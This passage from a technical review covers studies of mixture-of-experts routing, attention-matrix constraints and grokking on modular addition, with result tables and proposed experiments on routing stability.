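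Lin used two auxiliary losses to train the controller to identify which tokens needed the full network. To create the training labels, Lin compared the model's final loss when a token used the full network with its final loss when the token did not. One auxiliary loss trained the controller to predict this difference, and the other trained it to rank tokens by the difference.

Removing both losses, which had seemed to provide helpful guidance, improved the model on all three seeds for both controller designs. The model reached the chosen loss levels sooner, and training time fell from 2.87 hours to 1.75.

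Lin suspects that the labels described the wrong situation. They were based on the assumption that a token would use the full network at every later layer, but only half of the tokens did so at each one. If the choices were independent, a token with four such layers ahead would use the full network in all of them only one time in 16. A choice that looks harmless under that assumption could therefore be harmful in practice. Lin has not ruled out other explanations, and the result applies to only one pair of loss strengths. The study measures the speed of ordinary learning, not grokking.

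### Different routes can lead to similar quality

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) tested whether different routing schemes produce equally good models. If they do, the exact routes may not matter much. The study used language models of about 80 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on Wikipedia text, and compared five ways of using a router that scores experts by the angle between vectors. Some versions chose all of a token's experts at once, while others chose a few, updated the token's vector and then chose again.

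They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

| Routing | Runs | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Five angle-based designs | 15 | 33.93–34.72 |
| Standard learned router | Not stated | 32.76 |
| Frozen random expert positions | 1 | 35.03 |
| Fixed assignment by position in the text | 1 | 36.04 |

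The five designs were equivalent within the researchers' chosen margin of about one point of perplexity, though six of the ten pairs differed by a small but statistically detectable amount. The standard router did better, but it had 5.3 times as many routing weights. Giving the angle-based router the same number closed 67% of the gap.

Routing by position in the text is perfectly stable, because a token at a given position always uses the same expert, but it ended about two points behind the best learned design. Perfect stability was evidently not enough for the best result, although this comparison uses only one seed and the fixed rule ignores the content of the text.

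Routing may also have had little effect in these models because the experts contributed little. A dense model with only 12 neurons in each feed-forward layer, which used the same amount of computation per token, reached 34.49, and the angle-based mixture-of-experts models were hardly better. Routing might make a larger difference in a model whose experts contribute more.

The equal-quality result leaves the question of timing open, because designs that reach similar final quality can learn at different speeds. In shorter runs of 5,000–20,000 steps, the designs that choose experts repeatedly had an advantage of up to 8.8%, but by the end of the 50,000-step runs, the repeated design was about 2% behind the one that chooses once. In Smithline and Mascioli's experiment on modular addition, a grokking task, most of the networks with frozen routers eventually learned the task but took almost three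 times as long.

### Constraints on attention

Attention also routes information, but between positions in a sequence rather than between experts. Its query and key matrices determine how much information each position takes from the others. In *Directions That Don't Drift*, Guerrero (2026) tested whether constraining these matrices changes grokking.

The constraint on each matrix W is

WᵀW = I

which means that its columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Training can rotate the columns but cannot make them longer or shorter. Weight decay therefore has no effect on these matrices, although it still shrinks the rest of the network.

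Guerrero trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, with 40% of the pairs in the training set, for 20,000 epochs. Each row of the table covers five seeds. The second setting averages squared gradients over fewer steps and raises the learning rate gradually at the start.

| Optimiser setting | Query and key matrices | Runs that grokked | Median epoch for those runs | Average test accuracy, last 5,000 epochs |
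|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Ordinary | 5 of 5 | 4,985 | 78% |
| Default | Constrained | 4 of 5 | 8,785 | 57% |
| Adjusted | Ordinary | 5 of 5 | 2,230 | 95% |
| Adjusted | Constrained | 2 of 5 | 8,840 | 82% |

The constrained networks were slower and less reliable under both settings. The difference between the paired runs was statistically significant with the adjusted setting (p = 0.019) but not with the default one (p = 0.18). With five seeds, a non-significant result is weak evidence of no effect. Guerrero concludes that the weights whose size matters must be elsewhere in the network and that the constraint leaves the timescale of grokking unchanged, but the results do not support the second conclusion.

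The constraint may not have caused the difference either, because the constrained matrices also used a different update rule. In Guerrero's separate image experiments, the update rule accounted for the whole gain over an earlier constrained method.

Training was unstable in every version. Accuracy repeatedly collapsed, even on the training set, which made single runs misleading. In the first runs, the constrained network ended at 97.0% test accuracy and the ordinary one at 61.1%, which seemed to favour the constraint. But when Guerrero repeated the ordinary run with the same settings and seed, it ended at 97.3%.

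Smithline and Mascioli found that a network can learn modular addition without training its attention layer. With that whole layer frozen at its random starting weights, dense networks reached 100% accuracy and mixture-of-experts networks reached 99.8%. With the feed-forward part frozen instead, they reached only 3.9% and 1.6%. These are final accuracies, so they do not show whether freezing attention delayed grokking.

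### A direct test of routing stability

None of these studies adds a loss on routing stability to a task that groks. A simple version would penalise changes in the router's softmax values since an earlier checkpoint:

L_stability = (1/N) Σ ‖pₙ(now) − pₙ(earlier)‖²

Here pₙ lists the values for all the experts on input n. If two experts' values move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the penalty for that input is 0.08. The loss would discourage all changes, including useful ones. Applying it too early might preserve routes that suit memorisation, so researchers would need to try several starting times.

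Modular addition also allows a stricter test, in which a table assigns every pair of numbers to an expert before training begins. A random table would be a poor choice because a delay in grokking could come from the random division of the data rather than from fixing the routes. With 30% of the pairs in the training set, each of four experts would train on only about 960 pairs, and less data usually delays grokking.

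A better approach, based on the idea behind *Grouter*, would be to record the expert choices of a network that has already grokked and use them from the start in new networks. A second group could use the routes of a network that had only memorised its training pairs. Routing would be stable in both groups, so if the first group alone grokked sooner, the content of the routes would matter more than their stability.

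The copied routes could also reveal part of the answer. Choosing among four experts can convey up to 2 bits, while identifying one of 113 answers takes about 6.8. The researchers would therefore need to check how well the expert choice alone predicts the answer. They would also need to compare any speed-up with the one from dropout, which already brings grokking forward to about epoch 2,100 on this task.
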